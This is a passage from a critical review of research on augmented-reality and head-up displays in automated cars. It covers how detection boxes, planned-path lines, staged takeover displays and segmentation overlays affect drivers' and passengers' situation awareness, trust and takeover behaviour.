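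Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the three overlays, or in awareness between boxes alone and the path alone, so the evidence does not establish a strict ranking. Drivers could plausibly still learn more about the scene from boxes, which direct attention to individual road users, and more about the car from the path, which draws attention to the strip of road ahead of it.

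Seeing the planned path also seems to reassure people who aren't controlling a car. In *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024), 394 people in Australia watched short videos of automated driving. Showing the planned path reduced their stress and made them more inclined to use automated vehicles. Both effects are welcome for passengers, but less stress and more trust could lead drivers who have to catch the car's mistakes to check less. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

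### Mediation and moderation

If boxes make drivers more aware, and greater awareness makes them more likely to take over, then awareness *mediates* the effect of the boxes. *Moderation* means that one factor changes the strength of another's effect. For example, if boxes help a great deal when drivers are alert but hardly at all when they are drowsy, then alertness moderates the effect of the boxes.

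The abstract of *From Awareness to Intent* calls awareness a "moderating factor", but the path analysis tested mediation, and its results are consistent with mediation. Path analysis estimates each link in a proposed chain and multiplies them together. Boxes raised awareness by 0.840 units compared with no overlay, and each unit of awareness raised the tendency to take over by 0.512, so the effect of boxes through awareness was about 0.43 (0.840 × 0.512). The direct effect is any influence the display has by other routes.

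| Display, against no overlay | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.431 (0.173 to 0.688) | 0.009 (-0.679 to 0.696) | 0.440 |
| Path | 0.327 (0.084 to 0.570) | -0.342 (-0.998 to 0.313) | -0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 (0.019 to 0.400) | -0.018 (-0.636 to 0.601) | 0.191 |

These are units of a probit model, which converts a score into a probability. For a driver with an 85 per cent chance of taking over, an extra 0.431 would raise the chance to about 93 per cent. Only the boxes had a clear effect on lead time through awareness. The effect was 0.170 (0.018 to 0.321), apparently in seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels a little over 2 metres in that time.

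Wang and colleagues describe the takeover results as consistent with full mediation, meaning that the displays work almost entirely through awareness. The direct effects are too uncertain to support this, because their intervals include both substantial benefit and substantial harm. For the path display, the best estimate of the direct effect is a harm about as large as the gain through awareness, so the overall effect is about zero.

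A more serious problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over. Drivers who had just braked for a pedestrian had more reason to report having understood the situation than drivers who had just hit one. Knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it could partly explain the link between awareness and takeovers. A SAGAT test just before the takeover would avoid this problem.

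In a separate regression analysis, the relationship between awareness and takeovers differed between the displays (p = .03), which is also some evidence of moderation. The single figure of 0.512 in the path analysis may therefore average over quite different relationships. The same regression produced the non-significant main effect of the display, but it held awareness constant and so excluded any effect the displays had through awareness, which is how they are supposed to work. Wang and colleagues do not report the takeover rate for each display, which would have been more informative.

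### Signals from the brain and muscles

Wang and colleagues also recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG) and muscle activity with electromyography (EMG), because self-ratings cannot show what a driver was doing in the seconds before a takeover. They placed 32 dry electrodes on the scalp, and muscle sensors on the forearm and calf to detect the first signs of steering or braking. They compared the EEG during each ten-second event with the EEG from the four seconds before it.

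Drivers who rated themselves as more aware had less alpha activity, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second, over the parietal region towards the back of the head. Alpha activity there usually falls when people attend to something they see. It was 0.48 units lower for each additional point of self-rated awareness (0.13 to 0.83), but the whole model explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. It is unclear whether the alpha response came earlier or later in more aware drivers, because Wang and colleagues write that it came earlier, while the positive coefficient in their results would ordinarily mean that it came later.

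The muscle sensors detected preparation in 190 of 218 events. Preparation was more likely at night, even though takeovers were later and rarer then, so tense muscles did not mean that a driver was about to respond well. How aware drivers felt was not significantly related to when their muscles became active. Wang and colleagues tested whether the displays changed brain signals by changing drivers' awareness, but their models did not fit the data. The recordings may therefore provide a marker of attention, but they do not explain how the displays work.

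### Small groups, a practice failure and a simulator that paused

With 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Wang and colleagues calculated that they had more than an 85 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, but only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium one. The lack of a significant effect on perceived safety or takeovers is therefore weak evidence that the displays make no difference. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that do reach significance, so the true gains in awareness and trust may be smaller than those reported.

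Wang and colleagues did not test whether the displays worked differently by day and night, or for visible and hidden hazards, because the groups were too small. It is therefore unclear whether the boxes help with the hidden hazards that drivers found hardest, or only with hazards already in plain view.

Before the experiment, every driver went through one practice failure with their assigned display, so they knew how to take over but also knew that the car would fail without warning. Those with an overlay could also learn what a failure looked like on it. Six more failures followed in a single drive. An owner whose car has driven for months without a mistake would expect one much less, and might not think to look for a missing box. Such a driver would probably take over less often than the 85 per cent measured here, and may benefit less from the displays.

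The simulator paused whenever it detected a takeover. If the driver took over within the event window of about ten seconds, even with just a firm tap on the brake, the simulator skipped the rest of the event and credited the driver with avoiding the hazard. The results therefore do not show whether the driver would have stopped in time, swerved into another lane or taken the wrong action. Wang and colleagues classified takeovers outside the window as errors but do not report how many each group made, so a display that often made people brake unnecessarily could still have looked successful.

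Taking control can be difficult in itself. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers steer a simulated car whose automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning in every automated trial. In one mode, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation gave up control when the driver steered hard enough. Drivers felt less in control when the car resisted their steering or seemed to have different intentions. An overlay might alert a driver to the conflict sooner, but the driver would still have to override the automation's steering, and a simulator that pauses after 10 degrees of steering leaves out most of that effort.

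### When nobody has to supervise

A missing box can prevent a crash only if someone notices that it is missing and can intervene. A Level 3 driver who is reading an email will not see a green line running through a pedestrian. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied such silent failures in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, and Wang and colleagues report that drivers occupied with other tasks responded more slowly and left their lane more often. A Level 3 car therefore needs another way to catch its own errors, whatever it displays.

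Even at Level 2, the supervising driver may not be watching the road. In one of two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, the driver had been searching for navigation on the infotainment screen, according to MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). The drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator had just practised responding to a failure and expected more, so they represent the best case for supervision.

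The findings on awareness and trust could also apply to passengers at Levels 4 and 5, since neither depends on having a steering wheel. Passengers might learn more about the street from boxes alone than from a fuller display, and might trust a car more if it shows its path, even when it drives no better. Experiments with passengers would have to confirm this, because people who are not looking for failures may interpret the same graphics differently.

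Showing a passenger that the system has failed could be harmful. Suppose the camera system misses a pedestrian, but the car's radar detects them and the car brakes in time. If the display uses only camera data, the passenger sees no box around the pedestrian, who appears to be in danger even though the car has already responded. Showing how certain the car is about each detection might reduce the alarm, but a passenger who still believes the car has missed someone can do little except worry or ask it to stop.

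## Overlays during a takeover at Level 3

A Level 3 car can issue a takeover request when it recognises that it is reaching its limits, but not when it fails silently. The request tells the person that they have to drive, but they may not know why or what to do, because they may have been reading or watching a film. An overlay can mark an obstacle and show a way around it, but it also gives them more to look at when they have very little time.

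### From the request to the first action

*Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a takeover as a series of mental steps in which the driver moves their attention back to the road, recovers situation awareness and decides what to do.

Suppose someone is reading an email in a car travelling at 100 km/h when the car detects a broken-down lorry 194 metres ahead and issues a takeover request. The *time budget*, from the request until the car would hit the lorry, is seven seconds. In that time, the person has to notice the request, look up, find the lorry, check whether the next lane is free, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. If they brake at 8 m/s², they need the last 48 metres to stop, which leaves about 5.3 seconds for everything before the braking.

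An overlay cannot help until the person looks up. Vezzani and colleagues conclude that visual cues alone cannot draw back the attention of someone who is completely disengaged from the road, and that adding sound or vibration improves the response. Once the person is looking ahead, a marking can guide their eyes to a hazard such as a lorry. *Cooperative Saliency-based Obstacle Detection and AR Rendering for Increased Situational Awareness* (2023) proposes a windshield display with unobtrusive cues that point to whatever triggered the takeover request.

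A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by braking hard after one second without noticing a van close behind. In the studies that Vezzani and colleagues reviewed, graphics at a fixed position shortened reaction times. Graphics aligned with the scene also improved situation awareness and led to smoother, less aggressive manoeuvres.

### Staged against simultaneous presentation

A display can present all its information with the takeover request or spread it over several seconds. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches in 21 drivers aged 20 to 30, after excluding three others with poor eye-tracking data. The drivers watched films of about 14 seconds in which an automated car approached a broken-down vehicle or roadworks. The time budget was always seven seconds.

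The display showed drivers what they had to do, why, and how. The simultaneous version showed everything at once, while the staged version added information in three steps and kept each element visible until the end.

| Time after the request | Information | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | What | A warning icon and the text "Please take over" |
| 1.5 seconds | Why | A hazard icon, a short explanation and a marking on the hazard |
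| 3 seconds | How | A line showing the path to take, and a text instruction such as to change lanes to the right |

Chen and colleagues also made a static and an animated version of each display. In the animated versions, the warning icon pulsed twice a second, the text changed colour and the path line flowed forwards. Every driver saw all four combinations with both hazards.

The next table compares the two kinds of timing, averaged over static and animated graphics. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot.

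| Measure | Simultaneous | Staged | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first fixation on the information (seconds) | 1.21 | 0.60 | < .001 |
| Number of fixations on it | 6.5 | 3.2 | < .001 |
| Average length of a fixation (seconds) | 0.27 | 0.21 | .002 |
| Average eye movement between fixations (pixels) | 182 | 143 | .003 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 69.9 | 78.3 | .008 |
| Understanding of the car's intentions (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.36 | .045 |
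| Acceptance (-2 to +2) | 0.97 | 1.07 | .20 |

Several of these benefits depended on the graphics being static. Staging cut the time until the first fixation from 1.48 to 0.28 seconds with static graphics, but hardly changed it with animated ones (0.93 and 0.92 seconds). Staging also shortened eye movements and improved ratings of understanding only when the graphics were static. Chen and colleagues suggest that people keep rechecking graphics that change, which would fit the longer fixations they found with animation. But rechecking does not explain why the first step, an icon and a short text, took over half a second longer to attract a first look when animated than when static.

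Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lower number of fixations is ambiguous. Drivers may have searched more efficiently, or they may have looked less because the staged display showed less during the first three seconds. Multiplying the number of fixations by their average length gives about 1.7 seconds of looking at the simultaneous information and 0.7 seconds at the staged information. Three fixations are roughly one for each step, so some drivers may have missed a step. The experiment did not test whether drivers knew which lane to take.

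The ratings have a similar weakness because some of the questions favoured staging. One usability item was about whether the display presented too much information, and one of the three items on understanding the car's intentions was about whether the order of the information matched the participant's own thought process.

The most important limitation is that nobody took over driving, because Chen and colleagues had told them not to. Participants were also already watching the road when the request appeared. The experiment therefore shows how people read the graphics, but not how quickly they would look up from an email or how well they would then drive.

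In a real takeover, staging could take up time the driver needs. At 100 km/h, the car travels 83 metres before the path line appears, and a driver who wants to stop before the lorry then has about 2.3 seconds left to start braking. A driver who looks up two seconds after the request would see the first two steps together, so the staging would be partly wasted. Chen and colleagues suggest displays that use eye tracking and other signals to adapt to the driver's state. Such a display could wait to show the reason for the request until the driver is looking at the road.

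### Three HUD styles across simple and complex scenes

*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) compares augmented reality with two other HUD styles found in Chinese cars. One is a simple picture of the lane lines and the driver's own car. The other is a moving miniature of the street with several lanes and the surrounding traffic. Both appear at a fixed position, whereas the augmented-reality version places graphics over the real lanes and road users.

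The 18 participants were young drivers, 11 of whom had driven less than 500 miles. They watched eight-second dashcam clips on a desktop monitor and clicked the mouse or pressed the space bar to take over. Each person saw each display at only one of three levels of scene complexity, so six people saw each combination of display and complexity.

The system in the study was Level 2+, an informal name for advanced Level 2 systems that the driver must still supervise. Zhou and colleagues timed drivers from the first visible sign of danger rather than from a takeover request. They therefore measured how quickly a supervising driver detects a hazard, which is only part of what a Level 3 driver has to do.

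Each cell in the table shows the average reaction time and the percentage of correct answers on a SAGAT test of situation awareness. The figures are midpoints between the averages for men and women, who were equal in number.

| Display | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple picture | 0.67 s, 67% | 0.97 s, 71% | 0.78 s, 64% |
| Miniature street | 1.36 s, 57% | 1.73 s, 59% | 0.74 s, 24% |
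| Augmented reality | 0.90 s, 93% | 0.77 s, 80% | 0.60 s, 84% |

In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues describe reactions with the miniature as significantly slower than with augmented reality, but give P = 0.09, which misses their own threshold of 0.05. In the results section, the overall effect of display type on reaction time is significant (p = .003), and the reported test statistic is consistent with that value. When they compared the displays in pairs, only the miniature and augmented reality differed significantly, and only in the medium-complexity scene. The figure in the abstract may be a misprint, but the results still do not support their conclusion that augmented reality gave the best takeover performance at every level of complexity.

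People reacted most slowly with the miniature, averaging 1.28 seconds across the scenes, compared with 0.81 seconds with the simple picture and 0.75 seconds with augmented reality. Augmented reality had a clearer advantage over the simple picture in situation awareness, averaging 86 per cent correct answers against 67 per cent, although the displays did not differ significantly in the medium-complexity scene. The miniature did worst on both measures, possibly because a driver has to match each small vehicle to a real one.

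The effect of scene complexity is harder to interpret because each level of complexity had only one hazard. A vehicle ran a red light in the simplest scene, the car in front crashed in the medium one, and a car drifted into the driver's lane in the most complex one. People reacted fastest in the most complex scene, perhaps because the drifting car was easy to spot.

### Fewer interventions without more trust

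A driver may intervene in an emergency manoeuvre even though the car is already dealing with the danger. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust*, tested whether augmented reality makes drivers more willing to let the car continue. In a simulator, eight drivers supervised a Level 2 car as it turned at a junction and came into conflict with a motorcycle. In the high-risk version, the two vehicles came within a second of colliding before the car braked.

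All eight drivers used three displays. One was an ordinary instrument panel, and another added warnings to the panel in green, orange or red, depending on how soon a collision would occur. The third, an AR-HUD, placed the same warnings over the road users. Drivers could take control whenever they wanted.

Despite the paper's title, neither trust (p = .76) nor perceived risk (p = .71) differed significantly between the displays. The takeover rate was lowest with the AR-HUD and highest with the ordinary panel, but the overall difference was barely significant (p = .049). Hu and colleagues do not report which pairs of displays differed, and with eight drivers the result could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

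Drivers may therefore have relied on the car more without trusting it more. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance allows for this. A driver who sees a red warning on the motorcycle knows that the car has detected it, and may decide to wait a moment longer however much they trust the car in general.

Hu and colleagues describe the interventions that the AR-HUD prevented as unnecessary. The simulated car did always brake in time, but the drivers could not be sure that it would. Supervising drivers have good reason to intervene when a collision is less than a second away. If the car had detected the motorcycle but failed to brake, the drivers who waited longest would have been in the most danger.

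The eye-tracking results favour the AR-HUD more clearly. Drivers spent 92 per cent of their measured viewing time looking at the road with the AR-HUD, compared with 87 per cent with the ordinary panel and 72 per cent with the coloured warnings on the panel. Some of the AR-HUD time must have been spent looking at the graphics. Drivers' pupils were also much smaller with the AR-HUD, which Hu and colleagues interpret as lower cognitive load. But pupils also shrink in brighter light, and the areas drivers looked at may have differed in brightness across the three displays.

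### Keeping the driver involved before the request

Drivers might handle a takeover better if they have stayed aware of the road. Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, propose a Level 3 display that occasionally offers the driver a small task, such as changing lanes or accelerating. The driver can decline; if they accept, they carry out the manoeuvre and the automation then resumes control. The tasks are meant to keep the driver's attention on the road while still letting them relax.

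Twenty people who had used driver assistance watched videos in a simulator cabin and acted as if they were cooperating with the car. They rated simple guide lines, moving graphics and the task-based display. They found the task-based display the most engaging (p = .0002) and were most willing to use it, but rated it the least comfortable to look at.

Sun and Zhao report in their abstract that the display significantly increased drivers' sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens, but their results table shows no significant difference (p = .41). They also conclude that the display kept attention on the road, but they report no gaze data, takeover times or workload scores. The idea could still work, especially if drivers actually carry out the manoeuvres, but so far the evidence shows only that people found the videos engaging. A driver who has to assess a lane change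 every few minutes may also find it hard to read or watch a film, which is much of the appeal of Level 3.

### Hazards that are still out of view

Roadside sensors and other vehicles can detect a crash several kilometres ahead, long before the driver or the car's own sensors could. A display could use this information to prepare the driver before the takeover request. Wiegand (2020), in *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that if a warning comes very early, the crash site may be clear before the car arrives, and drivers who receive many warnings about problems they never encounter may stop trusting the system.

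In Wiegand's first simulator experiment, 20 people wore a HoloLens headset. On one drive, it showed a three-dimensional picture of an accident for ten seconds before the takeover request. On the other, they had the same ten seconds without the picture. Average trust was slightly higher with the picture (4.53 out of 6) than without it (4.26, p < .001), and extra preparation time cannot explain the difference.

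In her second experiment, 20 people drove in virtual reality with a miniature model of the motorway floating above the gearshift. They could scroll along the model to find the hazard and see how far away it was. After the takeover, they averaged 14 km/h, compared with 31 km/h without the model, and steered closer to the free lane. They rated the effort at 5.6 on a 20-point scale, compared with 11 without the model.

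Those results do not show that the model itself helped, because only the drive with the model included an extra ten-second information phase, during which the participants' film was switched off. A plain message that a takeover was coming might have worked just as well. It is also debatable whether 14 km/h is a better speed on a motorway, where a very slow car may be hit from behind. Wiegand also notes that drivers have to look away from the road to use the model.

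In her third experiment, the information appeared on the windshield instead. In a simulator, 24 people faced hidden hazards, such as a fast vehicle approaching or a chain of braking cars, and could brake to avoid a collision. Everyone had a small map of the area within about 25 metres of the car. On some drives, the display added arrows, a warning symbol or wedges. A wedge is a triangle that extends beyond the edge of the display, and its unseen tip marks where a hidden vehicle is.

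| Display | Predicting what happens next (0 to 2) | Workload (0 to 100) | Usability (0 to 100) | Braking delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 1.52 | 25.8 | 80.1 | 0.73 |
| Map and arrows | 1.65 | 25.4 | – | 0.60 |
| Map and warning symbol | 1.71 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 0.35 |
| Map and wedges | 1.83 | 31.4 | 68.8 | 0.60 |

The dash marks a score that Wiegand gives only in a chart. The braking delay counts from the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. On average, people braked too late with every display, and the delay did not differ significantly among them (p = .51).

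Wedges helped people predict what would happen next better than the map alone (p = .001), but they required more mental effort than the warning symbol and were less usable. The symbol was easy to understand because people already knew what it meant, although it did not show where the hidden vehicle was. This suggests showing wedges when drivers have several minutes to work them out, and the familiar symbol when they must brake immediately. Wiegand advises against using red for early information, because drivers have learned to react to it at once and might brake for a hazard still kilometres away.

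### The same annotations at different levels

Annotations that help a supervising driver may not help during a Level 3 takeover or reassure a passenger. A direct test would show the same annotations to people at two or more levels of automation. Vezzani and colleagues group the studies in their survey by the role of the person in the car and list a few under more than one role, but they do not describe any such comparison. The closest result is from You (2024), who, according to Zhou and colleagues, found that augmented reality shortened reaction times in both manual and automated driving. This does not show how supervising drivers compare with people who are free to look away.

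Comparing separate experiments is a poor substitute, because the same measure can mean different things at different levels of automation. In Wang and colleagues' study of silent failures, more takeovers meant better supervision because the car was making a mistake, whereas in Hu and colleagues' study, fewer takeovers were supposed to be better because the car was handling the danger. After a Level 3 request, everyone is supposed to take over, so the useful measures are how soon and how well they do it. A Level 4 passenger may have no controls and so be unable to take over.

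Researchers could run a direct test by showing people the same simulated street with the same graphics but giving them different roles. One group would supervise the car, another would read until a takeover request, and a third would ride as passengers. Researchers could pause the simulation at the same moment for everyone and test their situation awareness, then ask about mental demand, trust and perceived safety. The reading group, which represents Level 3, would need to be split in two, because annotations shown throughout the drive might work differently from those that appear only with the takeover request.

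Such an experiment could also test a suggestion by Vezzani and colleagues that aligning graphics precisely with the road may matter less as people become less involved in driving. A driver with seven seconds to avoid a lorry benefits from a marking on the lorry itself, while a passenger who only wants to know why the car is slowing down might be just as satisfied with a line of text.

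## Colouring every object the vehicle detects

A passenger who never has to drive may still want to know whether the car has detected the people crossing ahead. The detection annotations in the Ulm film showed this by colouring every road user and signpost the software recognised.

### From pixels to coloured figures

A full-HD video frame has about two million pixels, and semantic segmentation gives each one a class. To make an overlay, software tints the pixels in a few chosen classes, for example red for people, and leaves the road and the buildings unchanged.

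In semantic segmentation, two pedestrians who overlap in the view form a single region. Instance segmentation separates them, and panoptic segmentation combines the two methods. *Panoptic-DeepLab* (Cheng, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes a fast panoptic network. One part classifies every pixel. Another part finds the centre of each object and estimates where each of the object's pixels lies relative to that centre. The software uses these estimates to group the pixels into objects, then gives each object the class that most of its pixels received.

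The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the set for training and testing such software. The network scored 84.2 per cent on mean intersection over union, the usual measure of accuracy. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network colours 900 of them plus 100 pixels of the wall behind, the overlap is 900 pixels and the combined area is 1,100, which gives a score of 82 per cent. Researchers calculate this score for each class over all the test images, then average the scores across classes.

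A system can score highly and still make errors that matter to a passenger. A distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that missing the person entirely barely lowers the score. The score also does not reflect whether the colouring stays steady from one frame to the next.

Designers can choose which colours to use. For *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (2021), Colley, Eder and colleagues reviewed 157 papers on segmentation for automated cars, 50 of which included an example image. The papers had no common colour scheme, although most used one similar to that of Cityscapes. Colley and colleagues coloured pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signposts, and used hue to show the class of object rather than urgency or certainty. They marked every object in these classes because they assumed that people would think an unmarked object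 had not been detected.

### A simulation with perfect recognition

In the first experiment, 32 people watched five versions of a 50-second animated drive through a lively city. One version had no display. Two showed the coloured objects on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, and two used augmented reality to colour the objects in the view through the windows. With each display, one version coloured only moving road users and the other also coloured signs, both without errors.

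The table gives the average scores. Dashes mark averages that Colley and colleagues do not state.

| Version | Cognitive load | Trust | Situation awareness (SART) | Usability (0 to 100) | Preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | – | 4.29 | 16.25 | – | 3.91 |
| Tablet, moving objects | 7.36 | 4.59 | – | 64.1 | 3.38 |
| Tablet, moving objects and signs | – | 4.65 | 16.94 | 62.7 | 3.34 |
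| Augmented reality, moving objects | 5.91 | – | – | 73.8 | 2.31 |
| Augmented reality, moving objects and signs | 5.70 | 5.17 | 19.56 | 77.7 | 2.06 |

Augmented reality required less effort than the tablet, probably because people did not have to match a small picture to the street. Adding signs made the tablet slightly less usable and augmented reality slightly more usable, which fits this explanation. Every significant difference that Colley and colleagues report involves the tablet, so the experiment does not show that coloured objects take less effort to watch than an ordinary view. They nevertheless write in their introduction that augmented reality reduced cognitive load.

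Trust was significantly higher with the full augmented-reality version than with either tablet version. The difference from no display was larger, at 0.88 points, but just missed significance (p = .051). This was partly because trust ratings varied more without a display, and partly because of a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Five versions make ten possible pairs, so the correction multiplies each p-value by ten. Without it, the p-value would have been about .005, which is reasonable evidence that perfect colouring raised trust.

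The experiment also supported the assumption about unmarked objects. The car was the same in every version, but participants rated it worse at recognising signs when the display coloured only moving road users than when augmented reality coloured the signs too. Marking only the objects that people tend to overlook, as Gao and colleagues recommend for drivers who supervise the car, could therefore make a car look less capable than it is.

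One participant wrote that they felt safer and more in control with the colours, and that without the colours they had been alert at every encounter with another road user. A driver supervising the vehicle still needs that alertness, unlike a passenger.

### Real footage and a real recognition model

For the second experiment, Colley and colleagues filmed a three-and-a-half-minute drive through the centre of Ulm with a phone mounted at the passenger seat. They then used Panoptic-DeepLab to colour the film and left its mistakes in. A new group of 41 people watched the film with and without the overlay, which covered both moving road users and signs. This time there was no tablet version.

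| Measure | No overlay | Overlay | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (SART) | 16.61 | 21.02 | Yes (p = .002) |
| Cognitive load | 8.05 | 8.85 | No |
| Trust | 3.31 | 3.32 | No |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 68.1 | 66.9 | No |

Situation awareness scores rose because participants gave higher ratings to their understanding and to the attention they could supply, but nobody tested what they had noticed. In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (2024), Jansen, Colley and colleagues interpret a high SART score as a sign that people received more information. If they are right, an overlay could raise the score by adding information, even if viewers still missed the parked vehicle pulling out.

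Colley and colleagues chose SART because people's perceived awareness may predict how they act. They expected passengers who feel aware to be less inclined to take over. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on silent failures, however, more aware drivers were more likely to take over. Both could be true if awareness helps people let the car drive when it is performing well and take over when it is failing. That requires accurate awareness, which a self-rating such as SART cannot establish.

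Participants rated the car's object recognition higher with the overlay, even though the overlay let them see the car's recognition errors. Their ratings of its steering and speed control did not change significantly. They seem to have credited the car with detecting the objects they saw coloured, without concluding that it drove better or deserved more trust.

### Why trust rose in one study and not the other

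The two experiments are consistent on cognitive load. The first found lower load with the overlay than with a tablet, which the second did not include, and neither found that the overlay reduced load compared with an ordinary view. A 2026 paper, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, sums up the research as finding better situation awareness but no change in trust or cognitive load. That summary fits the second experiment well but leaves out the first.

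The results do differ on trust, which rose by 0.88 points in the simulation but by only 0.01 with the real network. Colley and colleagues do not say whether the two trust scales had the same range, so only the changes within each experiment are comparable. The most obvious explanation for the difference is the quality of the recognition. In the simulation, the colours gave people no reason to doubt the car, while the real network missed objects and its colours flickered.

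But the real street also had more pedestrians, the film was four times as long, and the viewpoint was different. In the first experiment, people saw five versions of the same drive and may have rated the one without a display lower because they had seen the others. A cleaner test would compare three versions of a single film of a real street: without colours, with the network's colours, and with those colours corrected by hand.

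### Flicker as a sign of uncertainty

Flicker occurs when the software processes each frame separately. If a distant cyclist is only just recognisable, a slight change in light or position can change the classification, and the red tint may appear and disappear several times a second.

Colley and colleagues kept the flicker on purpose. They argue that it conveys the car's actual recognition performance better than an abstract symbol does. A bar on the dashboard can show that the car's detections are uncertain, but not which ones. If a family on the crossing is solid red and the cyclist behind them flickers, the passenger can see that the car is detecting the cyclist less reliably.

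Flicker is an unreliable signal, though. A network can be consistently wrong, and the steady colour then looks trustworthy. The colour can also flicker around the edge of a pedestrian the network has clearly detected. A car that tracks objects over time, or checks the camera against radar, may identify them with much more certainty than its raw camera frames suggest. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that more sensors and continuity between frames could make the output more accurate and more pleasant to watch, but maintain that their overlays reflect the state of the art.

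Flicker also draws attention to the least certain detections, whether or not they matter. One of the 41 participants asked for outlines instead of filled shapes and for as little flicker as possible. A participant in the 2024 study reported noticing some cars and pedestrians slightly later because of the flashing. Neither study compared flickering colours with steady ones, so there is no direct evidence that viewers understood the flicker as uncertainty rather than a display fault.

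*Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Peillard and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation with bounding boxes, spotlights, arrows and a zoomed view in five driving scenarios. The best choice depended on the scene, and boxes and spotlights were more effective when objects were partly hidden or ambiguous. This makes sense because segmentation colours only the visible part of an object. If a parked van hides all but a pedestrian's head, the overlay adds only a small red patch.

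### What an unchanged average can hide

Colley and Rukzio (2022), in *Challenges of Explainability, Cooperation, and External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, cite the segmentation study as an example of their efforts to improve calibrated trust by showing uncertainty. In a comment that fits that aim, one participant wrote that the overlay had made them realise how poor the recognition still was, and described their greater trust without it as "over-trust". The average trust rating did not fall, so if this participant's rating did, at least one other participant's must have risen.

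Four invented passengers show how the same average can result from quite different changes. Suppose that the car deserves a trust rating of 3.

| Passenger | Without overlay | With overlay: nobody changes | With overlay: everyone moves to 3 | With overlay: high and low swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

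Only the passengers who all move to 3 have become calibrated. In the last column, the overlay has made passengers who trusted the car too little trust it too much, and those who trusted it too much trust it too little, yet the average is the same. If the car actually deserved a 2, the passengers who had all moved to 3 would be trusting it too much.

Trust ratings varied about as much with the overlay (standard deviation 0.75) as without it (0.76), so there was little or no convergence on a single appropriate level. These figures don't show whether most people kept their opinion or many changed it in opposite directions. To find out, researchers would need each person's change in trust and a separate measure of how well the car performs. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) found in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that the way studies across the field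 measure calibration often limits what they can conclude.

### Videos that viewers chose themselves

Researchers chose the streets in both 2021 experiments. Jansen and colleagues wanted to know which situations other people would expect to be difficult for an automated car, and whether an overlay would work there too. They built a website where people could upload a video and get it back with annotations.

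The first trial of the website, with 76 people in the United States, used the 2022 Ulm film with all its graphics, including predictions and the planned path. Cognitive load rose from 9.5 to 12.0 out of 20 (p = .004), while trust did not change significantly.

Then 22 people, half of them university students, each uploaded a video of one to five minutes. The website coloured the road users and signs and added icons above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross. Participants rated their own video with and without these annotations.

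| Measure | Without annotations | With annotations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (SART) | 16.36 | 20.32 | .001 |
| Cognitive load (1 to 20) | 11.82 | 13.14 | .11 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.09 | .82 |
| Perceived safety (-3 to +3) | 1.51 | 1.23 | .31 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 4.73 | .72 |
| Car recognises all signposts (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 3.68 | .007 |

The results for awareness, load and trust match those of the second 2021 experiment, although this study used a different recognition network and many different streets. The fall in the signpost rating is new. Several participants commented that signs had stayed uncoloured, so they had good reason to lower their rating. People changed their opinion of one function without changing their trust in the whole car, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

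The rating for pedestrians did not fall, although participants noticed that the software had coloured roadside posts and pictures of people on a passing bus as pedestrians. The wording of the question may explain this, because a car that mistakes posts for people could still recognise every real pedestrian.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because it already matched what the car could do. They had no independent measure of this, and the participants' comments are evidence against it. One participant found the number of false pedestrians "shocking", which doesn't fit with having accurate expectations. Perhaps the errors lowered trust and the visible detections raised it by about as much, or perhaps participants assumed that a real car would have better software than a university website.

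The videos were also less demanding than Jansen and colleagues had hoped. Most showed crowds, cyclists or large junctions, but nearly all were filmed on dry days in good light. Only one was filmed in rain and one after dark, although bad weather and darkness are among the hardest conditions for a camera. About a third of the videos were filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, so those participants rated their trust in an imaginary car without seeing the road as a passenger would.

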